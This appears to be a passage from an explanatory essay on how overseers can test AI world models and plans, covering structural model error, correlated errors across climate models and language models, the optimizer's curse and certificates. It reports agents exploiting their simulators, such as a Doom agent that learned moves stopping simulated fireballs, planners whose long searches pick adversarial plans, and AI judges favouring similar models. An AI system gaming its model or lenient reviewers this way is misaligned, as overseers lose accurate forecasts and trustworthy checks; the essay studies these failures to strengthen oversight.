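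Four-week forecasts looked much better, but they weren't safe to bet on. The researchers imagined a casino that sets its odds by the student's four-week probabilities. Nine gamblers who know no more than the casino each follow a simple rule, such as staking a tenth of their money on outcomes that the casino rates between 1/16 and 1/8. In 2,048 simulations, most casinos with £1 million each went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted much beyond 40 rounds.

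If a model uses the wrong equation, its forecast can be narrow and in the wrong place, which Frigg and colleagues call the hawkmoth effect. In the butterfly effect, by contrast, small errors in the starting state grow. Someone with the right equation can handle those errors by running the model from many starting states. The forecast doesn't mislead, though it gradually spreads out until it is uninformative.

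Frigg and colleagues base their case that the problem is widespread on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have proved that some systems can't be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have only plausibility arguments, not a rigorous proof, that forecasts will generally fail as they did in the pond example.

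In their reply, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg accept that structural errors destroy forecasts in some cases but question how common this is. They argue that the mathematics shows a small error can grow, but not whether it will or how fast, and that there is no general way to measure how close two equations are. Frigg and Smith argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail.

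Dethier argues that the harm from a structural error depends on the precision and time span that people need, so the comparison with chaos is irrelevant. Newton's theory has the wrong structure, yet its error for Mercury after a century is about a fortieth of the apparent width of the moon. A prediction can also be fragile without any chaos. If a planet moves in an ellipse, the force on it falls with the square of its distance from the sun when the sun is at one focus, but grows in proportion to that distance when the sun is at the centre. Astronomers in the 17th century could hardly tell these two cases apart for a nearly circular orbit, so the orbit's shape was poor evidence for the law of gravity.

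The pond example supports judging models case by case. By week 32 the student's forecast looks much like the true one again, because both have spread out into the pond's long-run pattern. The wrong equation is therefore adequate for estimating how often the pond will be nearly empty over the years, but not for choosing a fishing date two months ahead. Frigg and colleagues warn that other systems may not behave so well in the long run. In *Climate modelling and structural stability*, Lam (2021) observes that both sides agree structural error is a real worry in some cases. Requiring full structural stability might disqualify most climate models, so Lam proposes checking whether the particular predictions are stable enough for their purpose. This standard is more useful to an overseer, but the developer still has to vary the form of the model slightly and show that the plan keeps its margin.

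### Neural world models

A neural network has no part labelled "soil" that a developer could remove. Sensitivity analysis of its parameters is also infeasible. Edeling and colleagues could not have applied their method to all 940 inputs of CovidSim, and a network may have billions of parameters that mean little individually. Researchers can switch off groups of units, but they don't know which process they have removed unless they know what those units represent.

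The overseer can vary the network's inputs instead. If the same storm falls on dry ground in one rollout and on soaked ground in another, the predicted inflow should differ. If it doesn't, the modeled link between soil moisture and inflow is missing or too weak, even if the network's average accuracy is high. Some of these tests need no record of real outcomes, because physics determines the direction of the change. For instance, opening a gate can't raise the water level behind the dam.

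Conservation checks work on any rollout that includes the relevant quantities, and they should cover its full length. A network that loses 0.1% of the stored water each simulated day will pass most one-day tests but lose nearly 10% over 100 days. If the network predicts only compressed features, the overseer first needs a reliable way to estimate volumes from them, which can introduce its own errors.

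The developer can imitate swapping a component by retraining the network with a different design or without one input, such as soil moisture. An easier test is to train several copies whose one-step predictions are about equally accurate and compare their long rollouts. If the copies give similar predictions for tomorrow but different answers on whether the early release beats the usual schedule, the plan depends on details that the one-step tests haven't settled. Similar rollouts are weaker evidence, since all the copies were trained on the same data. The developer could also train a second network to predict the errors of the first, but this is another form of discrepancy term and is no more reliable than the others outside its training data.

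Another option is to run the plan in a simple model whose parts people can name. Hydrologists could write one with a few equations for rain, soil, storage and gates. It will probably forecast ordinary days less accurately than the network, but they can simulate a landslide into the reservoir and see how the plan performs. If the AI's training records contain no landslides, tests on the network alone are unlikely to cover that case.

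## What agreement and disagreement among models show

Running a plan in both the AI's network and a simple model that people wrote gives the overseer two predictions to compare. If the network predicts that the river will peak at 9 metres and the hydrologists' equations give 10, the reservoir operator knows before the storm arrives that at least one of them is wrong. If both give 9 metres, the operator learns much less, because both may have left out the same thing. Agreement is stronger evidence the less often the two models make the same mistakes.

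### Three kinds of ensemble

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, distinguishes three kinds of ensemble by what varies from run to run.

| What varies | Name | Uncertainty it samples |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny details of the starting state | Initial-condition ensemble | Natural variability, and imperfect knowledge of the present |
| Parameters inside one model | Perturbed-physics (or perturbed-parameter) ensemble | Parameter uncertainty |
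| The whole model | Multi-model ensemble | Structural uncertainty, as far as the developers built different structures |

A good model of the atmosphere should produce different storms from nearly identical starting points, so differences between such runs don't show that the model is wrong. The other ensembles also contain this chance variation, and Ouranos' *Ensembles of climate simulations* notes that those ensembles can't isolate its contribution. An overseer should therefore run each model many times and compare the full ranges of results before concluding that two models disagree.

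The CovidSim study was a parameter ensemble because it consisted of thousands of runs of one model on different inputs. A set of neural networks that differ only in their random starting values is closer to a parameter ensemble than to a multi-model ensemble, because the networks share a design and training data.

### Counting independent models

Suppose *n* models have errors of about the same size, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two models. If the errors are independent, averaging the predictions divides the variance of the error by *n*. If they are correlated, it divides the variance only by the effective number of models:

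n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 models and *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A related formula covers yes-or-no judgments. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, that chance is

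p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each approve 10% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad plans get past both, but if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, 5.5% do. At that correlation, the second model catches 45% of the first model's mistakes instead of 90%.

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't show how often all the models are wrong together. For example, two groups of three models might each judge four plans. In the first group, all three models misjudge plan A, and a different model misjudges each of the other plans. In the second, all three are right about plan A, and a different pair misjudges each of the other plans. In both groups, every model is wrong about two plans and any two models are wrong together about exactly one, so the correlation between their errors is zero and the formula gives three independent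 models. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the plans in the first group and on none in the second.

Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a gap of this kind in 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 cases, this rate is uncertain (the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%), but an overseer with enough past cases should count the joint failures directly.

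### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists usually take the average of many models as their best projection. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) questioned the underlying assumption that each model contributes independent information. They examined 24 models and found that the effective number of independent models was much smaller. Models from the same research centre resembled one another, but they also found similarities across all 24.

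Climate models resemble one another partly because modelling groups copy and adapt one another's code. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced 167 models to 12 main families. Models in the same family often behave alike. Giving every model equal weight counts widely copied code many times.

Models can also share an error that did not come from copying. Simpson and colleagues showed that most models simulate the recent trend in the tropical Pacific in the wrong direction.

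The problem became urgent with CMIP6, the sixth round of an international comparison of climate models. A model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming it eventually produces when carbon dioxide doubles. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. Other evidence pointed to a lower sensitivity. Very sensitive models tended to reproduce past temperatures badly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. The IPCC's sixth assessment put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C.

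The panel therefore dropped the plain average for its projections of global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming, then combined that average with projections from a much simpler climate model set to the best estimate of sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, this gave 0.2 to 0.7°C less warming by 2100 than the plain average.

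The panel published these corrected projections only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers who study local rainfall or heatwaves still have to use the models' uncorrected projections. Carbon Brief suggests leaving out models whose transient climate response, a measure of how fast they warm, falls outside 1.4 to 2.2°C. This removes about 40% of the models and gives almost the same projected global warming as the panel's method.

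Several researchers object to choosing models in this way. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of an earlier generation predicted significantly better than the full set. A model that warms too fast can still simulate other things well. WMO's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024) reports a study arguing against excluding such models from regional projections, because global warming is not always a good guide to regional change. Carbon Brief partly concedes the point, citing drought in the American southwest as a very uncertain risk that has little to do with a model's sensitivity. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) adds that the hot simulations remain useful for "what if" questions.

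Both sides can be right, because they have different purposes. The panel had evidence about global temperature from outside the models, including the ice age, and it would have been odd to ignore it. That evidence is little help in judging which model best simulates clouds over one valley. Researchers can also avoid much of the dispute by comparing all the models at the point where each reaches, say, 2°C of warming, whatever year that happens in. They can then use the hot models' predictions about a world 2°C warmer without affecting the estimate of when it arrives.

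### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Combining models can work very well when their errors partly cancel. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, research teams submitted forecasts with uncertainty ranges, and the Hub combined them into one. Teams could use any data and method, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

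*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks in 55 places: the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the United States as a whole. The baseline predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level, with an uncertainty range based on past weekly changes.

| Forecast | Error relative to baseline | Share of outcomes inside the 95% range |
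|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst single model | 3.17 | 87% |

The combined forecast had only slightly less error than the best single model, but nobody knew in April 2020 which model that would be, and nine of the others did no better than the baseline. Only the combined forecast beat the baseline in every location. Although it was rarely the best forecast for a given week and place, it was also rarely bad, which makes it very useful to an overseer who has to choose a model before the results come in.

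The forecasts became less accurate further into the future. Across the models, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at 20 weeks was roughly three to four times the error at one week.

The combined forecast also did poorly when the epidemic changed course. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and averaging can't remove an error that most of the models share. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The shared error may be partly due to the models' assumptions, since only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period, but Cramer and colleagues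 didn't test this. A plan is usually meant to change the course of events, so an overseer should give more weight to a model's accuracy at turning points than to its average score.

### Networks trained alike

AI developers often train several copies of a world model and treat disagreement among them as a warning that the prediction is unreliable. But models can agree and still be wrong, as the weather networks trained without strong cyclones were about Hurricane Lee.

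Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested the warning on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block across a floor. They trained three networks to predict the next scene, then changed the world partway through each run. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position was 2.8 times as large, but disagreement among the networks fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

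To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier camera frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about how the block had been moving. The predictions hardly got worse. The networks had been trained on only one kind of floor, where the current frame and the robot's action almost determined what came next, so they learned to predict without using the block's motion. But a slippery floor can be detected only from that motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this, since none of its members would detect the change.

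The gap between the prediction and the next real frame did grow, roughly doubling on the slippery floor. This helps a robot that can stop after one step, but it comes too late for a plan that can't be reversed. The experiment covered only one task, and its networks had much less training than the published model they were based on. However, the published model also failed to account for the block's motion.

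Disagreement did help predict error in the ordinary simulated world, where its rank correlation with the real error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to 0.22 by fifteen steps. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar limit in other simulated tasks, where disagreement ranked the errors well close to the training data (0.68) and no better than chance away from it (0.03). *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that in another common design, disagreement stops tracking the accumulated error in long rollouts, and the model then overestimates its rewards. So an overseer can use disagreement among copies to find the harder cases in familiar conditions, but can't take agreement as evidence that the conditions are familiar.

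Training the copies to differ is not an easy remedy either. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that encouraging large classification networks to differ made the ensembles worse, because the loss in each network's accuracy outweighed the benefit of variety.

### Language models from different developers

Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which limits what an overseer gains by asking several of them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have led them to match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, and so did accurate models from different developers.

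In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge from the Qwen family judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. An AI that reviews another AI's plan may therefore approve it partly because the reviewer would have made the same mistakes.

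Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts independent models too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, allowed for the difficulty of the questions and found that it explained only a small part of the problem. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula they counted as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. (The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so a few of the errors may be defensible readings.)

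A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

Numerical estimates are closer to what a world model produces, and models' errors seem to overlap more on them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.64 to 0.83, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values. At those correlations, averaging 15 models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 to 1.5 independent ones would. Models from the same family didn't have clearly more similar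 errors than other models did.

Choosing a model from a different developer therefore helps less than people expect. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers used another way of reading the models' internal activations. This can happen because, in their formula, joint mistakes depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on the correlation. A less accurate checker from another developer may therefore catch no more errors than a better one from the same developer.

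There may be better ways to choose models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' answers together. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of equal ability, a useful but modest gain.

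All of these studies used models that newer models have since surpassed, and none tested predictions about plans. The correlation for a particular kind of plan might be higher or lower than in these studies, so an overseer has to measure it.

### Building a comparison that can reveal errors

Suppose the reservoir operator finds from records of past storms that the errors of any two AI models have a correlation of 0.8, while those of an AI model and the hydrologists' equations have a correlation of 0.2. If all the models are about equally accurate, five AI models count as 1.2 independent models, while one AI model and the equations count as 1.7. The operator therefore gains more from adding one model that goes wrong for different reasons than from adding four more AI models, as long as the different model isn't much less accurate.

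To find such models, the operator can look for differences in what the developers did:

- **Data.** One model might learn from river gauges and another from satellite images. If both use the same rain forecast, they share its errors however different they are inside.
- **Method.** A trained network can fail because its data lack a certain kind of case, and a set of physical equations because its authors left out a process.
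- **Developer.** Different teams make different simplifications. But a company that trained its model on another model's output, or started from the same published network, has not really built a second model.

Where a reasonable non-AI model exists, as it usually does for floods, epidemics and power grids, it is the most valuable addition. For a plan to reorganise a company, there may be nothing better than a few experienced people, who should write down their predictions before they see the AI's. AI models with search tools need the same precaution, because they might otherwise find and copy one another's forecasts.

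Several models with a common origin shouldn't outvote the rest. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving one vote to each family of models rather than to each model. This helps most when one family is much larger than the others and every family is right more than half the time.

The models should all run the plan and the reference plan with the same outside inputs, and the overseer should first compare how the models rank the two plans. Suppose an early release is worthwhile when the chance of an overflow is above 10%. If one model estimates that chance at 12% and another at 25%, the estimates differ a lot, but both support the early release.

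Now suppose the AI gives 12% and the hydrologists' equations give 7%. The plain average is 9.5%, which favours the usual schedule. If the AI gets two thirds of the weight, the average is 10.3%, which favours the release. An almost arbitrary choice of weights would then decide what the operator does, so it is better to find out first why the models disagree.

The operator can start by giving both models the same rainfall. If their results then match, the models differed only in the rainfall they assumed, and a weather service can help settle that. If not, the operator can compare the predicted flow into the reservoir, then the water level, then the flow over the spillway, to find where the two rollouts first differ. The network may, for example, predict much more runoff from wet ground. The operator can then check both models against past storms that fell on wet ground, where their predictions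 differ. Even a hundred storms on which the models agree would not show which one to believe. The operator can also measure how wet the ground is now, since it may be too dry for the difference to matter this time.

Sometimes the records contain no case where the models' predictions differ, or the storm is due tomorrow and there is no time to look for one. The operator then has to choose a plan while the models still disagree, and should at least check what the most pessimistic credible model predicts, even if no other model agrees with it.

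## How searching for the best plan exploits a model's errors

When an AI compares a thousand release schedules and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, that schedule can come out on top because it is good or because the world model overrates it. The more schedules the AI compares, the larger the model's error about the winner is likely to be. The model can therefore be right on average about all thousand schedules and still be badly wrong about the one the AI proposes. A test that averages over ordinary schedules won't show this error.

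### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each option's estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

Suppose every plan is truly worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among 3 plans is then 0.85 on average. That average rises to 1.5 for 10 plans, about 2.5 for 100, and about 3.2 for 1,000, and all of it is error. Nobody picked the reference plan for its score, so its estimate isn't inflated, and the decision margin includes the whole overestimate.

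Real differences between the plans reduce the effect, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they found that if three plans have true values 1 apart, the chosen plan falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average (the original figure was 0.22). If the true values are 2 apart, the average shortfall is 0.21.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the overseer would have expected before seeing it. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

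corrected estimate = prior average + α × (estimate − prior average)

α = 1 / (1 + σ²_error / σ²_true)

Here *σ_true* is how much the plans' true values vary and *σ_error* is the typical size of the errors. Suppose the AI compares 100 schedules whose true advantages over the usual one average zero, with a standard deviation of £1 million, while its errors have a standard deviation of £2 million. Then α is 0.2. The winning schedule will typically appear to be £5.6 million better than the usual one, and the correction reduces this to £1.1 million, which is what the operator will get on average. The winner is still the best choice of the 100, but it is no longer worth adopting if it costs £3 million to set up.

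When some estimates are less certain than others, the correction can also change the ranking. Suppose a familiar kind of release has an estimated advantage of £3 million, with a typical error of £1 million, and an untried one has an estimated advantage of £5 million, with a typical error of £3 million. The correction reduces the estimates to £1.5 million and £0.5 million respectively, so the familiar release now ranks higher.

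The correction requires knowing the uncertainty in both the estimates and the true values, as the forum essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. If the operator assumes errors of £1 million when they are £2 million, the winner's corrected advantage is £2.8 million instead of £1.1 million. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), which deals with business experiments, warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the choice of prior when somebody has selected the results. Past predictions and outcomes can help to estimate the size of the errors, but those records mostly cover ordinary plans, and a search tends to end at an unusual one, where the errors are probably larger.

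### Agents that exploited their own simulators

Reinforcement learning researchers call the same problem model exploitation. It can be worse than the curse suggests, because an agent keeps adjusting its behaviour towards whatever the model scores highly instead of choosing from a fixed list. The agent can therefore find an error that no random sample of plans would reveal.

The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They recorded random play in a version of the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. They trained a world model on the recordings and then trained an agent entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which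 works in the real game.

The researchers could adjust how much randomness the simulated game contained. With very little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent survived for 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in simulation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 steps for random play. With much more randomness, it survived for 918 simulated steps and 1,092 real ones, because flaws are harder to exploit when the simulated game doesn't respond the same way every time. But adding even more randomness made the simulation too hard to learn from, and survival in the real game fell to 753 steps.

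The problem arises partly because developers train a world model to predict and then use it to control something. Training for prediction favors accuracy on everything in view, whether or not it affects the outcome. One of Ha and Schmidhuber's networks reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in Doom, while a similar one for a racing game failed to reproduce the road tiles that determined the score. Training the network to predict rewards as well might fix this, but they note that the network might then be less useful for new tasks.

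In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) limited exploitation by keeping rollouts short. Their agent starts many brief rollouts from situations it has really been in, instead of a few long ones from the beginning, so errors have little time to build up. They also derived a limit on how far the real result can fall below the predicted one. The limit loosens as the agent's behaviour moves away from the behaviour that produced the training data. Taken literally, the formula makes zero the best rollout length, which means not using the model at all. They justified short rollouts by measuring how fast the error actually grew, which was slower when the model had more training data.

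The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this method, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to where the model seems reliable. The method suits a robot that constantly collects new experience, but not a plan to flood a valley for the first time, because rollouts would have no real situations halfway through the plan to start from.

A better model reduces exploitation but doesn't rule it out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves, for worlds with finitely many states and actions, that if an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, any model whose ranking of behaviours differs from the true one puts some pair in the wrong order. The result holds even among behaviours that are all close to the best, though the proof excludes cases where all behaviours are equally good. The misranked pair may differ by a trivial amount,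 so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. If *δ* is the largest one-step error in total variation and each reward is between 0 and 1, then at planning horizons below roughly √(*ε*/*δ*) steps, the model never rates a behaviour more than *ε* above another that is really more than *ε* better. With *δ* = 0.01 and *ε* = 1, that limit is about 10 steps.

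### Longer searches and worse plans

Current world models have the same weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested published models that predict compressed features. In one task, an agent has to get through a door into the next room. The planner searches in 30 rounds, evaluating 300 action sequences in each. The researchers carried out its current plan after every round.

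The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while its predicted result kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point. At round 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates was real, but by round 20 only 44% was. Once the search has removed the clearly bad candidates, the predicted differences among the rest are mostly errors.

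The model's own output didn't show which plans were bad. Its predicted cost separated failures from successes about as well as chance, and the standard measures of how unusual a prediction looks did little better. A planner searches for sequences whose predicted ending is a convincing success, so the bad plans it picks look convincing too.

This task was an extreme case because of a mistake in the training data, where the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The plans exploited the resulting confusion with oversized movements. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success to 82%. But 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other 6 lost at most 8%. Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor guide to which planners will have the larger losses. For another task, correcting some of the network's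 internal statistics cut its prediction error on validation data from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that the search then lost rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

Replanning hides much of this. In the door task, an agent that stopped each search after 10 rounds and could plan a second time succeeded on 88% of problems. If a developer reports only that figure, the overseer learns very little about a plan that has to work the first time.

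An overseer can also ask how much of the failure comes from the search and how much from the model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the failure rate that no planner relying only on that model could avoid. If a different planner fails less often with the same model, the difference is therefore the minimum failure due to the original planner's search. In the door task, the full search failed on 61% of problems and the search stopped at round 11 failed on 44%, so at least 17 percentage points of the full search's failure rate were due to how the planner searched.

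For language-model agents, the evidence is less direct. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen-AgentWorld suggest changes to the actions of an agent built on a small Llama model, and predict what the changes would achieve. On a benchmark of calling software functions, the agent succeeded 69% of the time by itself and 22.5% of the time when it accepted every suggestion. On two other benchmarks, accepting every suggestion helped slightly. Acting on predicted improvements can therefore be much worse than ignoring them, but the experiment doesn't show what a longer search would do, because each agent considered one fixed suggestion per request.

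### Countermeasures and their costs

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same problems. Each figure is the share of problems that the final plan solved without replanning. The second task is moving a cube with a robot arm, and the last is set in another pair of rooms.

| Planner | Door | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
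| Actions kept within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five networks | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Limiting the search is the easiest remedy, but finding out where to stop takes real trials or a trusted simulator. It also misses any good plan that only a longer search would find.

**Staying near tested actions** keeps the planner where the model has data. On the cube task it didn't help, because only 3% of the actions were out of range to begin with. The bad plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. *Back on Track* (2026) similarly reports that keeping a robot's search close to its usual actions reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The restriction also stops the planner from finding improvements beyond the model's data, as *SAFER* (2026) points out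 for self-driving cars. Those improvements may be why people wanted an AI to plan.

**Pessimistic planning** subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's predicted value:

score = predicted value − λ × uncertainty

Suppose one release has a predicted advantage of £2 million with an uncertainty of £0.5 million, and another has £5 million with an uncertainty of £4 million. With λ = 1 the scores are 1.5 and 1, so the first release ranks higher. With λ = 0.5 they are 1.75 and 3, so the second does. The choice can therefore depend on λ, which nobody knows how to set exactly. The method also needs a measure of uncertainty that rises when the model is wrong, and disagreement among similarly trained networks often doesn't. Pessimism can do harm when the familiar plan is itself dangerous, because it favours carrying on as before. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a pessimistic rule for accepting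 suggestions brought the Llama agent to 94% and 91% on two benchmarks, but on another it brought the agent to only 42%, compared with 69% alone.

The round-trip check is another kind of penalty. A small extra network estimates how much movement would take the robot from one predicted state to the next. If the planned movements don't add up to that amount, the planner lowers the plan's score. The check added at most about 3% to planning time. But where the plain search already worked, it often lowered the success rate, in one case from 67% to 52%, so developers should test whether a planner needs it.

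**Repairing the model** with the planner's own failures also helps. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner learned to rely on grasps that missed a cube but that the world model predicted would attach it to the arm. The researchers ran the planner, trained the world model further on the failures, and retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83% to 89% with one world model and from 67% to 85% with another. They still can't predict when the planner will exploit the model's errors again. This remedy works only where failures are acceptable, though *SAFER* avoids some of them by staging dangerous situations offline and having an expert annotate them.

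**Scoring the winner with a held-back model** measures the overestimate directly. The planner searches with one model, and the overseer then evaluates the winning plan with another that was not used in the search. In the example of the 100 plans that are all truly worth 0, the planner's model rates the winner at 2.5 on average. If the held-back model's errors are independent, it rates the same plan at 0 on average, because the search did not select for its errors. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-back model still overrates the winner by 1.25 on average. Its estimate for any single plan is uncertain, so the method works best over many plans, where the average gap between the two ratings shows how much the search inflates its results.

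The held-back model must be kept out of the search. If the overseer rejects a plan and the AI keeps submitting new ones until one passes, the held-back model becomes part of the selection. Its score for the best of 10 submissions would then also be 1.5 too high. The main drawback of holding a model back is that the overseer must either pay for a separate model or withhold data that would have improved the planner's model.

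A separate team or AI system that gains nothing if the plan goes ahead should **search for conditions in which the plan fails**. The planner looked for actions that do well under the expected conditions, whereas this team keeps the actions fixed and varies the conditions. It might find that the early release floods the campsite if one gate opens two hours late and the river is already high. This search also exploits the model's errors, but in the opposite direction, because it favours conditions in which the model's predictions for the plan are too pessimistic. The team will therefore raise false alarms, and people have to check whether each failure is physically possible and whether another model also predicts it. If the search finds no failures, how reassuring that is depends on how hard the team looked and which model it used.

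### Why the validation data need renewing

Choosing between planners is also a search. Like the best of the twenty flood models tested on past storms, the planner that does best on a set of test problems will probably do worse on new ones, even if the developer never trained anything on the test problems.

A new planner also makes old tests of the world model less relevant, because it leads to situations and actions that the previous planner avoided. If the model passed its tests when the AI proposed modest releases from a reservoir, those results don't show that it is accurate for a planner that often empties the reservoir.

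The overseer therefore needs separate sets of cases for building the planner, choosing its settings and running the final test. Zhu and colleagues used 40 artificial worlds to settle their procedure, 80 others to audit it and 240 more for the final evaluation. They also prove that a single audit can safely support many later choices if it bounds the model's error for every action in every situation at once, but this is practical only in very small worlds. In larger worlds, once a result has influenced which planner or plan goes forward, the cases behind it count as development data, and the next decision needs new ones. New cases of rare events such as severe storms arrive slowly, so the overseer should limit how often anyone may look at the final test.

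## What a guarantee about a plan is worth

An overseer who has measured a world model's error on fresh cases still has to decide whether that error is small enough to trust a particular plan. One way to decide is to use a certificate, which is a calculated bound showing that, under stated assumptions, the plan beats a named alternative even after allowing for the model's errors. Researchers have built certificates for robots and language-model agents, and some hope to go further and prove that an AI's plans are safe.

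### Weighing a predicted gain against the model's error

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, describe a method called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) for world models that generate video of what a robot will do. Its certificate compares the planner with one fixed action, such as always pushing a block to the left:

certificate = predicted gain − model error × missing support

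The predicted gain is the model's estimate of how much better the planner will do than that action. The model error is the typical size of its error in estimating how good an action is, measured on data kept out of training. Missing support is large when the training data rarely contain the actions being compared.

Suppose the predicted gain is 0.30 and the model error is 0.10. If missing support is 2, the certificate is 0.30 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.10, and the planner passes. If missing support is 5, the certificate is 0.30 − 0.10 × 5 = −0.20, and the planner fails, even though the predicted gain and average model error are the same.

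In the simplest case, the planner always takes one action, which makes up a share *p* of the records, and the comparison action makes up a share *q*. Then

missing support = √(1/p + 1/q)

This is 2 if each action makes up half of the records, and about 5 if the shares are 4% and 96%. If nobody has ever taken the planner's action, it is infinite, so no predicted gain is large enough.

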